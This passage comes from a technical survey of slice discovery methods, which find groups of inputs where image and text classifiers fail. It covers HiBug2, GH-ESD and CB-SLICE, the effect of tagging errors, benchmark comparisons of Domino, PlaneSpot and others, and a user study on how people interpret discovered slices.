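Fixing the tags in advance helps avoid a problem in an earlier version, HiBug, which had "young", "teens" and "12" as separate age tags and so could put similar people in different slices. The enumeration was about 115 times faster than brute force for three attributes and 510 times faster for four. Tagging takes most of the time, around half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 parallel queries.

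Chen and colleagues tested three image classifiers on photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if accuracy on it was at least 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy. This gave 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, some of which are easy to interpret. For example, ResNet18 confused empty-handed white teddy bears with polar bears, and BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when a man-made object, such as a zoo fence, was in the picture.

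But the 1,086 slices don't each represent a separate fault in the model. When Chen and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84% to 86.2% on slices that shared a tag with it, which suggests that some overlapping slices have a common cause. On the other slices, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. Some slices will also be due to chance, because HiBug2 examines many combinations and a slice can have as few as ten images.

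HiBug2 can also suggest slices that the test data don't contain, by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one. In all three tasks that Chen and colleagues tried, performance on such slices was lower than overall performance, by 7.6% in classification and 64.6% in object detection. This extends the search to new combinations of tags, but only tags already on the list.

### GH-ESD: a sentence instead of a list of tags

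Some failures depend on a relationship that a list of tags can't express. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" could describe a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a person partly hidden by a bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches with whole sentences. It is for models that locate or outline objects, and it examines individual regions of an image because a detector may miss one car and find five others in the same picture.

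A language model proposes some hypotheses from general knowledge of the task, such as "bicycle at night". Others come from the data. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes sampled regions. A language model then looks for recurring attributes in the descriptions and turns them into hypotheses.

The vision-language model then checks each region against each hypothesis. GH-ESD doesn't use its yes-or-no answer directly, but converts the raw values a and b that it gives to "yes" and "no" into a matching score:

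score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal values give a score of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "yes" gives 0.88. If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, the detector should make more errors as the score rises. GH-ESD keeps the regions that score above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line to error against score within a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope in any window is above 0.2, which means the error rises by more than 0.02 for each 0.1 increase in score.

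Zhang and colleagues accepted "a dumpster that looks like a truck" on this basis but rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently with the score. On the same data, GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, compared with HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations, so an analyst has far less to read.

The test can pick up chance patterns, and it can also miss real failures. Chance patterns are a risk because the test takes the steepest slope from many windows. If five regions score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails on just the last two, the slope is 30. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which is less exposed to this problem and gave very similar results. The test can miss a failure that is equally common at every score, because the slope is then flat. If a detector misses 60% of bicycles at night, and the vision-language model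 is almost certain about every night-time picture, the scores barely vary and there may be no trend.

### CB-SLICE: concepts inside the model

HiBug2 and GH-ESD use one model to describe the inputs of another, so their descriptions may name things that the tested model does not use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model. In this type of network, a concept encoder gives a probability to each named concept in a list, such as "medium size", and a label predictor computes the answer from those concept predictions.

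An analyst can therefore change one concept prediction and rerun the label predictor to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model gives a small landbird a 0.8 probability of being a waterbird, partly because it gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7. When the analyst corrects "medium size" to absent, the waterbird probability falls to 0.3 and the model gives the right answer, so the mistake about size caused the error. If correcting "yellow beak" left the waterbird probability at 0.8, a mistake about the beak could not be the cause.

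CB-SLICE scores every concept in a similar way:

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) D(y₀ ‖ y) + cᵢ D(y₁ ‖ y)

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i, and y is the original list of class probabilities. The lists y₀ and y₁ are the class probabilities after setting the concept to absent and to present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. If setting "medium size" to present raises the waterbird's probability to 0.95, the two divergences are about 0.58 and 0.09, and T is 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.09, or about 0.24.

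This score measures how sensitive the answer is to a concept, without using the concept's true value, so it can be too low when the encoder is confidently wrong about the concept. If the encoder had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99, with the same answer of 0.8, setting the concept to present would change almost nothing, and the large divergence from setting it to absent would have a weight of only 0.01. T would be about 0.006, even though correcting the concept would still fix the answer.

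CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified inputs in each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the encoder's outputs for those concepts, with extra terms that favour slices whose members share both their true and their predicted concepts. To describe a slice, it changes each concept again and measures how much an input's membership of the slice changes. It uses the concepts with the largest effect as the slice's keywords, and marks whether each was predicted present or absent and whether that prediction was right.

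These marks can show which part of the model failed. In a test where the model had to add two handwritten digits, one slice contained pictures in which the encoder read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model answered 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the encoder correctly recognised two 1s, but the label predictor still gave the wrong sum. Konforti and colleagues had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s in the data red, and the failures were among the rare pairs that weren't red. More examples of those pairs might fix the problem, but better recognition of 1s wouldn't.

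A slice of landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds had "medium size" as a wrongly predicted keyword. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a watery background, the obvious explanation for such errors, wasn't enough on its own to cause them. For one slice of women in celebrity photographs, two tools that describe slices with an outside model returned "native" and "man", which would be little help in repairing the classifier.

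The keywords are closer to the model's computation than a caption is, because the model's answer depends on its concept predictions, and an analyst can measure how much by changing them. But the keywords don't explain the concept predictions themselves, such as why the encoder mistook a small bird for a medium-sized one. The slices contain only misclassified inputs, so their error rates are uninformative, as with high-error nodes in a Mapper graph. CB-SLICE also needs training data with labels for every concept. It can't be applied directly to an ordinary network, and if a developer trains a concept bottleneck model to replace that network, the explanations describe the replacement rather than the original.

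### Wrong tags and missing attributes

Slices built from named attributes are coherent only if the tags are right. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors hardly matter, since a few wrongly tagged images don't change a slice's average. That is reasonable for common attributes but not for rare ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images have some attribute, and the tagging model is right 97% of the time. It correctly tags 194 of the 200 but also wrongly tags 294 of the other 9,800, so 60% of the tagged group don't have the attribute. If the tested model gets 40% of the true slice wrong and 2% of everything else, its error rate on the tagged group is only about 17%. HiBug2 would miss this slice, because its threshold is 20 points below overall accuracy.

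Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, found the same problem in practice. They used CLIP to tag celebrity photographs and SliceLine to search the tags for failures of a classifier that should have recognised a person in each photograph. The classifier often mistook people in hats for artefacts. CLIP tagged 7,393 photographs as women in hats, and the classifier's error rate on them was 38%. According to the dataset's own labels, only 2,947 photographs showed women in hats, and the error rate on those was 69%, so at least 60% of CLIP's tags for this group were wrong.

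Bad tags also produced a misleading result. The highest-ranked slice was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP is unreliable at recognising pale skin. An engineer who trusted this result might have collected more pictures of pale people in hats, when hats were the main problem.

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such mistakes with a formula:

true error = [q × e_tagged − (1 − p) × e_untagged] / (p + q − 1)

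Here p is the share of "has the attribute" tags that are right, q is the share of "lacks the attribute" tags that are right, and the two values of e are the error rates on the tagged and untagged images. In the example with 10,000 images, the formula recovers the true 40%. When p + q is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information, and the method discards the slice, as it did with the slice about pale skin. A person has to estimate p and q, but Gannamaneni and colleagues got useful results with 60 images per attribute.

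The formula assumes that the tested model is equally likely to fail on correctly and incorrectly tagged members of a slice. This isn't always true, since a blurred photograph may be hard for both the tagging model and the tested model. The correction raised the estimate for women in hats from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true figure of 69%. It overshot for the other six of the top seven slices. For people with hats and no beard, for example, it gave 69% when the true figure was 51%.

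No correction can help if the attribute behind the failures is missing from the list. Most X-ray records, for example, don't mention drains. The search might instead return an attribute that often occurs with the missing one, and the analyst could then blame the wrong attribute for the failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may also be incomplete, even though they are written as sentences, which can describe more than tags can.

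A longer list of attributes covers more failures, and it is hard to know beforehand which attributes will matter. The question "Is a man-made object present?" seemed irrelevant to classifying bears until it helped identify BLIP's mistakes. But the number of possible slices grows quickly as attributes are added. With 72 yes-or-no attributes, there are 477,120 slices with three conditions, 52 times as many as with 20 attributes, and they all have to be tested on the same images.

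An embedding search doesn't need a list of attributes, so it can find failures that nobody thought to describe, but these can be hard to recognise. When Gannamaneni and colleagues inspected the top slices from Domino, Spotlight and a third embedding method on the same photographs, they struggled to tell what distinguished any of them. Domino's slice contained 64% of the classifier's mistakes, probably too many for one nameable cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that embedding methods could complement a search by attributes if the descriptions of their slices improved. For instance, an analyst could run an embedding search on the mistakes that no named slice explains, and add any attribute it reveals to the list.

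## How often do these methods find failures that are known to be there?

Researchers test slice discovery methods on models whose failures they already know. They usually plant a failure, for example by mislabeling one kind of training image, or pick a slice on which a model already does badly. They then run the method without giving it any information about that slice, and compare the slices it proposes with the known one. The best method in each test has found nearly nine in ten planted slices in simple artificial images, but only between about a third and three fifths of those in real data.

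### Three ways to score a search

Suppose a model has two error slices, 100 photographs of vintage cars and 40 of buses at night, and a method returns four candidates:

| Candidate | Size | Vintage cars | Buses at night | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Precision-at-10 is the share of a candidate's ten top-ranked members that belong to the true slice. If eight of the top ten images in C are buses at night, C scores 0.8, even though 40% of all its members are something else. Each true slice gets the score of its best-matching candidate, which favours methods that return many candidates. If a slice makes up 5% of the data, a random group of ten scores 0.05 on average, but the best of 25 random groups scores about 0.22.

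The discovery rate is the share of true error slices that a method recovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of its candidates that match no true slice. Both depend on thresholds. Suppose a candidate matches a slice if at least 80% of its members come from that slice, and the method recovers a slice if the matching candidates together contain at least 80% of the slice. A and B both match the vintage cars and together contain 91 of the 100, so the method recovers that slice. C is only 60% buses, so it matches no slice. D doesn't match one either. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate are both 50%. If both thresholds drop to 50%, C matches the buses and contains 30 of the 40, so the discovery rate rises to 100% and the false discovery rate falls to 25%.

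Plumb and colleagues defined the two rates this way, and let A and B count together because a person could see that both groups show vintage cars. The rates therefore penalise a method for merging two slices into one candidate, but not for splitting one slice in two.

### 1,235 models with a planted failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model trained on it and labels for the true error slice. Of these settings, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use short recordings of brain activity. The team planted failures in three ways, which match the usual causes of error slices. They made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class, created a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 between the right answer and another attribute, or gave wrong labels to 1% to 30% of a subclass. They kept a setting only if the gap in accuracy was at least ten points.

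Domino found only 36% of the true slices in a test that its own developers designed. No earlier method found more than 23%.

The simplest competitor grouped inputs by true label and prediction, without using an embedding. Each group is a cell of the confusion matrix, so all the collapsed lungs a model missed would form one candidate and all its false alarms another. On photographs with a planted correlation, this method did better than Domino's mixture model.

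To see how that can happen, suppose 800 of 1,000 collapsed lungs have a drain, and a model misses 5% of those and 60% of the other 200. It misses 40 + 120 = 160, and 75% of them have no drain, so ten misses picked at random would have a precision-at-10 of about 0.75. An analyst would learn nothing about drains from this split, because any developer can already list a model's misses. High precision on a correlation slice is therefore weak evidence that a method works unless the method also beats the plain split. Correlations make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, or 57%.

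Domino's mixture model was much better at finding the other two kinds of failure. On photographs with rare subclasses or wrong labels, its precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran the tests with simulated models, because a trained model may have other, unlabelled error slices, and a method gets no credit for finding one of those. For photographs, they generated random predictions that were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it. This removes any other coherent failure but also makes the search easier.

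The best embedding for photographs depended on whether the models were simulated or trained. With simulated models, CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, had a precision-at-10 of 0.57, nine points higher than BiT, which was trained on images alone. With trained models, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the model's own features by nearly 15 points on average. So a large outside network helped in this realistic test, but there was no sign that the captions did. For brain recordings, an embedding trained with neurologists' reports beat a seizure classifier's own features for both kinds of model, though in only 30 settings.

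Domino's descriptions did about as well as its search. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with wrong labels. It ranked the name in the top ten for about half of the slices or slightly more.

### From artificial shapes to real photographs

Plumb and colleagues' test, SpotCheck, uses artificial images so that the researchers know every error slice. The images show coloured shapes and text, and a model must decide whether there is a square. Each of the 100 configurations has one to three planted slices, and each slice combines five to seven features, such as a small orange square in the upper half of an image that also has a striped circle. The team mislabelled every training image in these slices, and the trained models then got almost every image in the slices wrong and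 about 99% of the others right.

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with objects marked by people. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were single objects, such as zebras, or combinations, such as elephants with people. In a smaller test on OpenImages, the models had to distinguish birds from other animals, and each slice was one kind of bird. The comparison included Barlow, which divides an embedding with a decision tree.

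| Method | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The drop from artificial images to photographs is larger than it looks because the team also relaxed the thresholds. Both thresholds were 80% in SpotCheck and 50% in COCO, and in OpenImages a method had to recover only 30% of a slice. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO may be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.05.

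Spotlight did better than Domino on artificial images and worse on COCO. The choice of embedding explains part of this difference. Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues replaced its CLIP embedding with the model's own features. CLIP was trained on images from the web, so it probably represents photographs better than it represents striped circles.

The very low false discovery rates greatly understate how many false candidates an analyst would see. Each method could return ten candidates, but the team counted only the top-ranked ones needed to reach the method's discovery rate. They also left out every configuration in which a method found nothing. Every configuration has at least one planted slice, so the rates don't show how many candidates a method returns when there is nothing to find. The team couldn't calculate the rate for COCO, because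 a candidate that matches no planted slice might still be a real failure.

Plumb and colleagues also chose each method's main setting by trying several values on 20 further configurations with known answers, which an analyst searching for unknown failures couldn't do. In those trials, PlaneSpot found 95% of the slices when the model's confidence had a small weight and 57% when it had none. Spotlight found 88% with a minimum size of 1% or 2% of the data, 49% with a minimum of 0.5% and 48% with a minimum of 4%.

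### Why several narrow slices are harder to find

On SpotCheck, every method found a smaller share of the slices when a model had more of them, and false discovery rates rose. Every method except Spotlight was also worse at finding slices with more features.

Plumb and colleagues checked both results on COCO. A model trained on photographs doesn't always learn a planted failure, and the team discarded 25 of their 90 configurations for this reason. Narrow slices were harder to plant when there were several, so they made up 54% of the successfully planted slices in models with one planted slice and 40% in models with three. To separate the two effects, the team built one set of configurations that varied only the number of slices and another that varied only how narrow they were, and both effects appeared again.

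Narrow slices are harder to find partly because they are small. Most features in SpotCheck take one of two values at random, so each extra feature roughly halves the number of matching images. A slice with five features contains about 6% of the images with squares, and one with seven contains about 1.6%. Spotlight may have been the exception because its minimum size in the main test was 1%, small enough for even the narrowest slices. A minimum of 2% gave nearly the same average result, but quite different results on broad and narrow slices.

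Another problem is that methods merge error slices when a model has several. A candidate with 60 images from one slice and 40 from another matches neither at a threshold of 80%. The discovery rate is then zero, even though the model got every image in the candidate wrong.

Plumb and colleagues looked at the slices each method had missed and worked out where their images had gone:

| Method | In a candidate that matched the slice | In a candidate that merged slices | In a candidate with too many unrelated images | In no candidate |
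|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 57% | 42% | 0% |
| Domino | 38% | 36% | 24% | 0% |
| Spotlight | 46% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| Barlow | 15% | 39% | 44% | 2% |

The methods may merge slices because they use errors in the search. The team gave them only images with squares, so every error was a square the model had missed. Two slices of missed squares have the same true label and the same prediction, so only the embedding can separate them. The more weight a method puts on errors, the more likely it is to merge the slices.

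The embedding usually contained the information needed to separate the merged slices. Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map for ten configurations with a lot of merging. In eight of them, the true slices were easy to tell apart by eye, but the clustering step had joined them. Merging matters to engineers because fixing one failure can make another worse, so they need to know about both.

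### Newer methods on the same benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested their method, InfEmbed, on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, and Yu and colleagues tested theirs, MCSD, on the same benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 for trained models. The figures in the InfEmbed comparison are for photographs only.

| Comparison | Method | Rare subclass | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
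| InfEmbed | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| InfEmbed | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| MCSD | MCSD | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| MCSD | Domino | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| MCSD | Spotlight | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| MCSD | PlaneSpot | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

InfEmbed also beat Domino on X-rays and brain recordings, except for brain recordings with wrong labels, where it scored 0.81 against 0.90.

The gaps of four to eight points between InfEmbed and MCSD in the table are very weak evidence that InfEmbed is better, because Domino's scores vary by more than that between the two comparisons. They differ by 13 points for rare subclasses and 9 points for correlations, in opposite directions. Including the X-rays and brain recordings in the first comparison wouldn't remove these differences, since Domino's average, weighted by the number of settings, would be about 0.41 for rare subclasses and 0.49 for correlations.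 The two teams must have run Domino differently or used different selections of settings.

PlaneSpot came first in all three of its developers' tests and last in all three columns here.

Wang and colleagues also recreated SpotCheck with some of its features. InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 versus 0.85), but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 versus 0.07). The discovery rates they list for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow match the original SpotCheck results exactly, so they probably copied these figures rather than running the methods on the new images. If so, only PlaneSpot can be compared directly with InfEmbed.

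### Datasets with well-known biases

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known error slices. In the pet pictures, for example, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors, so the error slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The table gives precision-at-10 on concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
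|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had advantages in this test. It searched only the inputs the model got wrong, and its list of concepts included attributes behind the known failures, such as the background of the bird pictures. The test therefore doesn't show how well CB-SLICE would do if the list lacked the attribute behind a failure. For most of the other methods, the team chose the number of groups by the silhouette coefficient, which had already worked poorly for choosing an embedding for GEORGE.

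Most of these error slices come from a misleading correlation. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a plain split by label and prediction works well for slices of this kind. Konforti and colleagues didn't include that split for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of CB-SLICE's high precision comes from looking at the model's mistakes.

HiBug2 also scored low on ordinary networks, between 0.25 and 0.60, so the unusual type of model doesn't explain its low scores. It scored below Domino on three of the four datasets and above it on the digits, but the differences on the digits and the celebrity photographs were within the margin of error. HiBug2 returns combinations of tags, and a true slice can be spread over many of them.

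### A language benchmark that mostly measures something else

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEIM, a benchmark for models that classify text, and a method called Edisa. Edisa is a mixture model like Domino's, but it records how far each prediction was from the right answer instead of only which class the model chose. The team used nine datasets, covering tasks such as judging grammar and detecting abusive comments, and three language models that were already a few years old (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA).

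In the main test, a method learns from labelled examples and then flags new, unlabelled inputs that the model will probably get wrong. The score is the share of flagged inputs that the model did get wrong, averaged over the nine datasets:

| How inputs were flagged | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| The model's lowest confidence | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| Domino | 51% | 47% | 38% |
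| At random | 31% | 32% | 18% |

On average, Domino did no better than a list of the inputs the model was least confident about. The comparison is a little unfair to Domino, because the team took as many low-confidence inputs as Edisa had flagged, while Domino often flagged more. The bigger limitation is that a method can score well in this test without finding a slice. A list of low-confidence inputs isn't sorted into groups, and the inputs may have nothing else in common.

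DEIM also has a test that is closer to slice discovery. The team collected inputs that a model had got wrong and that shared a feature, such as a negation or a reference to a particular religion. They mixed these with as many random inputs and measured how well a method grouped the chosen ones into error slices. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29% for Edisa and 28% for Domino, although Edisa had been clearly better at flagging errors.

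### Why there is no overall ranking

A discovery rate and a precision-at-10 measure different things, so a method that scores 0.48 on COCO isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 0.61 on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark. Even tests that use the same measure may differ in their thresholds, how badly the model fails on the planted slices, how many candidates a method can return, and whether someone tuned the method on known answers.

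In all six papers, the method that the paper introduced had the best overall result. Developers know how to set up their own method, and they may design a test around the problems it was built to solve, so a method's results in other teams' papers are more informative. Those results leave PlaneSpot's ranking very uncertain. Domino, however, did better than Spotlight in every comparison on real images, whether by its own developers or by Plumb, Yu and Konforti and their colleagues, though the difference on OpenImages was only 0.01. Plumb and colleagues' results suggest that some of this advantage comes from CLIP.

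None of the six comparisons includes a Mapper-based method. The closest Mapper experiment is the one with noisy digits, in which Carlsson and colleagues created the failure themselves. They measured how much their correction improved the model's accuracy, not whether the groups in the graph matched a hidden slice.

Mapper could be scored on these benchmarks. They require a set of candidates and a rule for ranking new inputs. In the digit experiment, the failure modes could serve as the candidates, and the classifiers that recognised them could rank new inputs. Mapper might avoid some merging, since it can keep distant groups with similar errors apart. However, it produced around 40 failure modes for a single kind of noise. That splitting would not lower the discovery rate, but an analyst would still have to look through all the groups, and some of them could be false.

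### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues chose to mislabel every training image in a slice because milder methods often failed. They tried the alternatives on 50 configurations of artificial images:

| How the team tried to plant the failure | Configurations in which it worked |
|---|---|
| Random wrong labels for 50% of the slice | 36 of 50 |
| Random wrong labels for 30% of the slice | 5 of 50 |
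| No images from the slice in the training data | 0 of 50 |

A model that had never seen a particular combination of shapes could still recognise the square in it. Only mislabelling the whole slice caused a failure every time, but developers rarely mislabel real data so consistently.

This choice probably makes the failures easier to find, partly because the model gets almost every image in the slice wrong. By contrast, the hip-fracture detector described earlier still caught 91% of the fractures in its weak subclass. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted milder failures and found them particularly hard to discover when the rarity, correlation or labelling error was slight.

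Another reason is that a model can learn to give wrong answers for a specific combination of features only if it can recognise that combination, so its own features must separate the slice from other images. This helps methods that search those features, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight. But a model that fails because a subclass is rare may never have learned to tell that subclass apart. This could explain why PlaneSpot did well on SpotCheck and badly on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, although the two tests differ in other ways too. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether planted failures differ from natural ones.

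They also used PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps of ordinary models to look for some natural failures that earlier researchers had reported. Most were visible on the maps, but many appeared as small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people, for example, looked more like scattered outliers than a group.

Natural failures can also be much milder. Earlier researchers had suggested that an ImageNet model recognised a fish called the tench partly by the hands holding it. On the map, the model's confidence was low mainly for tench under water. Plumb and colleagues then collected 40 new pictures from the web for each of three settings. The model got all 40 right when a person was holding the fish, 39 when the fish was in a net and 35 when it was under water. Accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower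 under water than when a person was holding the fish, but five mistakes in 40 pictures are too few to be sure the weakness is real.

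## Do people draw the right conclusion from a discovered slice?

Most slice discovery methods return a set of examples, and a person then has to work out what they have in common. An engineer who concludes that a car's object detector misses stop signs in snow might send a team to photograph snowy roads, or delay the car's launch in cold regions. If the detector detects them just as well in snow, the company has spent its money on the wrong problem. Benchmarks with known slices don't test whether people interpret the examples correctly.

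*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) asked people to describe discovered slices, then checked whether the model was less accurate on the groups they described.

### A test with 15 students

The team trained an image network on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and studied its natural errors instead of planting any. They chose aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and for each object used only photographs that contained it, so every error was a failure to detect it.

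For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings, and the top four from PlaneSpot, which clusters the model's own features. For comparison, they also made four groups of randomly chosen misses per object, which brought the total to 60 groups.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each described 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people described each group. For each group, they saw the 20 top-ranked images, with the misses outlined in red. They wrote one description of where the model fails, selected the images that matched it and rated how hard the group was to describe.

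To check the 180 descriptions, the team used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted each description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They dropped 44 descriptions for which they couldn't find 15 matching photographs, which left 136. For each of these, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching photographs with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that CLIP rated closest to the object's name alone. A description counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching photographs.

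They also tried two other ways of checking:

| Check | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Same matching photographs, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Photographs that fit the description better than the object's name, compared with all photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The results differ because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures first. The model recognised 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The main check allows for this by comparing two sets that CLIP selected in the same way. Fewer descriptions pass the second check, which doesn't allow for it, and more pass the third, which tends to find harder pictures. The share of correct descriptions is quite uncertain, but the order of the three conditions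 was the same every time.

In the main check, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The four researchers who ran the check had also developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

A third of the descriptions people wrote from random errors were right, probably because a model's misses are already concentrated in difficult pictures. Someone who looks at 20 giraffes that the model missed and notices that several are far away may well have found a real weakness without any clustering.

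The study's significance tests treat every description as independent, although each participant wrote 12 and three people described each group, so the p-values are probably too small. The team could check 51 of the 60 descriptions of random errors but only 43 of Domino's 60. If every unchecked description was wrong, the figures would fall to about 30% for random errors and 52% for Domino. The unchecked descriptions are unlikely to explain Domino's lead, because the lead was just as large in the third check, which covered 160 of the 180 descriptions.

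The check may also have helped Domino, which uses CLIP to form its slices. The matching photographs came from the same pool that the methods had searched, so they may include some of the errors that led to the description. Each verdict is also imprecise, because with 15 to 40 photographs, the margin of error on the model's accuracy can exceed 15 percentage points.

The results also come from one model and five familiar objects. The students had no specialist knowledge of the pictures and needed none to recognise objects such as giraffes. A radiologist looking at collapsed lungs that a model missed might notice at once that the patients had no chest drains, or might be more easily swayed by expectations about which cases are hard.

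### Easy to describe, but not more often right

Participants found the discovered slices easier to describe than the random errors. On average, their descriptions matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. On this measure alone, where many earlier evaluations stopped, PlaneSpot would have looked as good as Domino.

But the number of matching images, a simple measure of coherence, did not predict whether a description was correct. Its correlation with the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Among descriptions of discovered slices, 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% overall. With fewer than 90 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3, and errors in the check would tend to hide a link. Even so, an analyst can't rely on coherence to tell a correct description from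 a wrong one.

People also described the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 discovered slices, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. Actual agreement may be even lower, because the team counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so, and the annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent.

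Some of this disagreement may come from the slices rather than the viewers. In a pilot study, participants who could write whatever they liked often joined two groups with "or", as in silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group per description. If a slice merges two failures, as often happened in the benchmarks, two viewers can each describe one of them correctly and still disagree.

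### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Plumb and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 200 photographs of zebras with people, and wrong on the other 20. A slice discovery method that looks for errors might return just those 20. Seeing that the model got every photograph in the slice wrong, a viewer would naturally conclude that it can't handle zebras with people, when it fails on only one in ten.

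The slice's error rate and the error rate of the group it seems to depict are different quantities. Gannamaneni and colleagues write the relationship as

group error = r × e_in + (1 − r) × e_out

Here r is the share of the group's members that are in the slice, e_in is the error rate on those members, and e_out is the error rate on the rest of the group. In the zebra example, r is 0.1, e_in is 1 and e_out is 0, so the group's error rate is 10%.

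The viewer can see the error rate inside the slice (e_in), but not the share of the group that the slice contains (r) or the error rate in the rest of the group (e_out). If a slice contains 10% of a group and the model gets all of those images wrong, the group's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. If it contains 80% of the group and the model gets 70% of those images wrong, the range is 56% to 76%. Coherence doesn't narrow these ranges, because it measures what share of the slice's members fit the description, not what share of the images that fit the description are in the slice.

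Methods that use errors to form slices, including Mapper with an error filter, make this problem more likely. Precision-at-10, which Konforti and colleagues still used in 2026, doesn't penalise misleading slices, because it scores only the candidate that best matches each true slice.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) used Domino to cluster the errors of a strong image classifier. A captioning program described one cluster as a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom. The caption made sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched it. The caption may have described the pictures accurately but left out whatever caused the errors.

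A description can also be too narrow. If a model does badly on all zebras, but the slice happens to contain only zebras with people, an engineer might collect more pictures of zebras with people and not fix the errors on other zebras.

### Find the whole group before judging it

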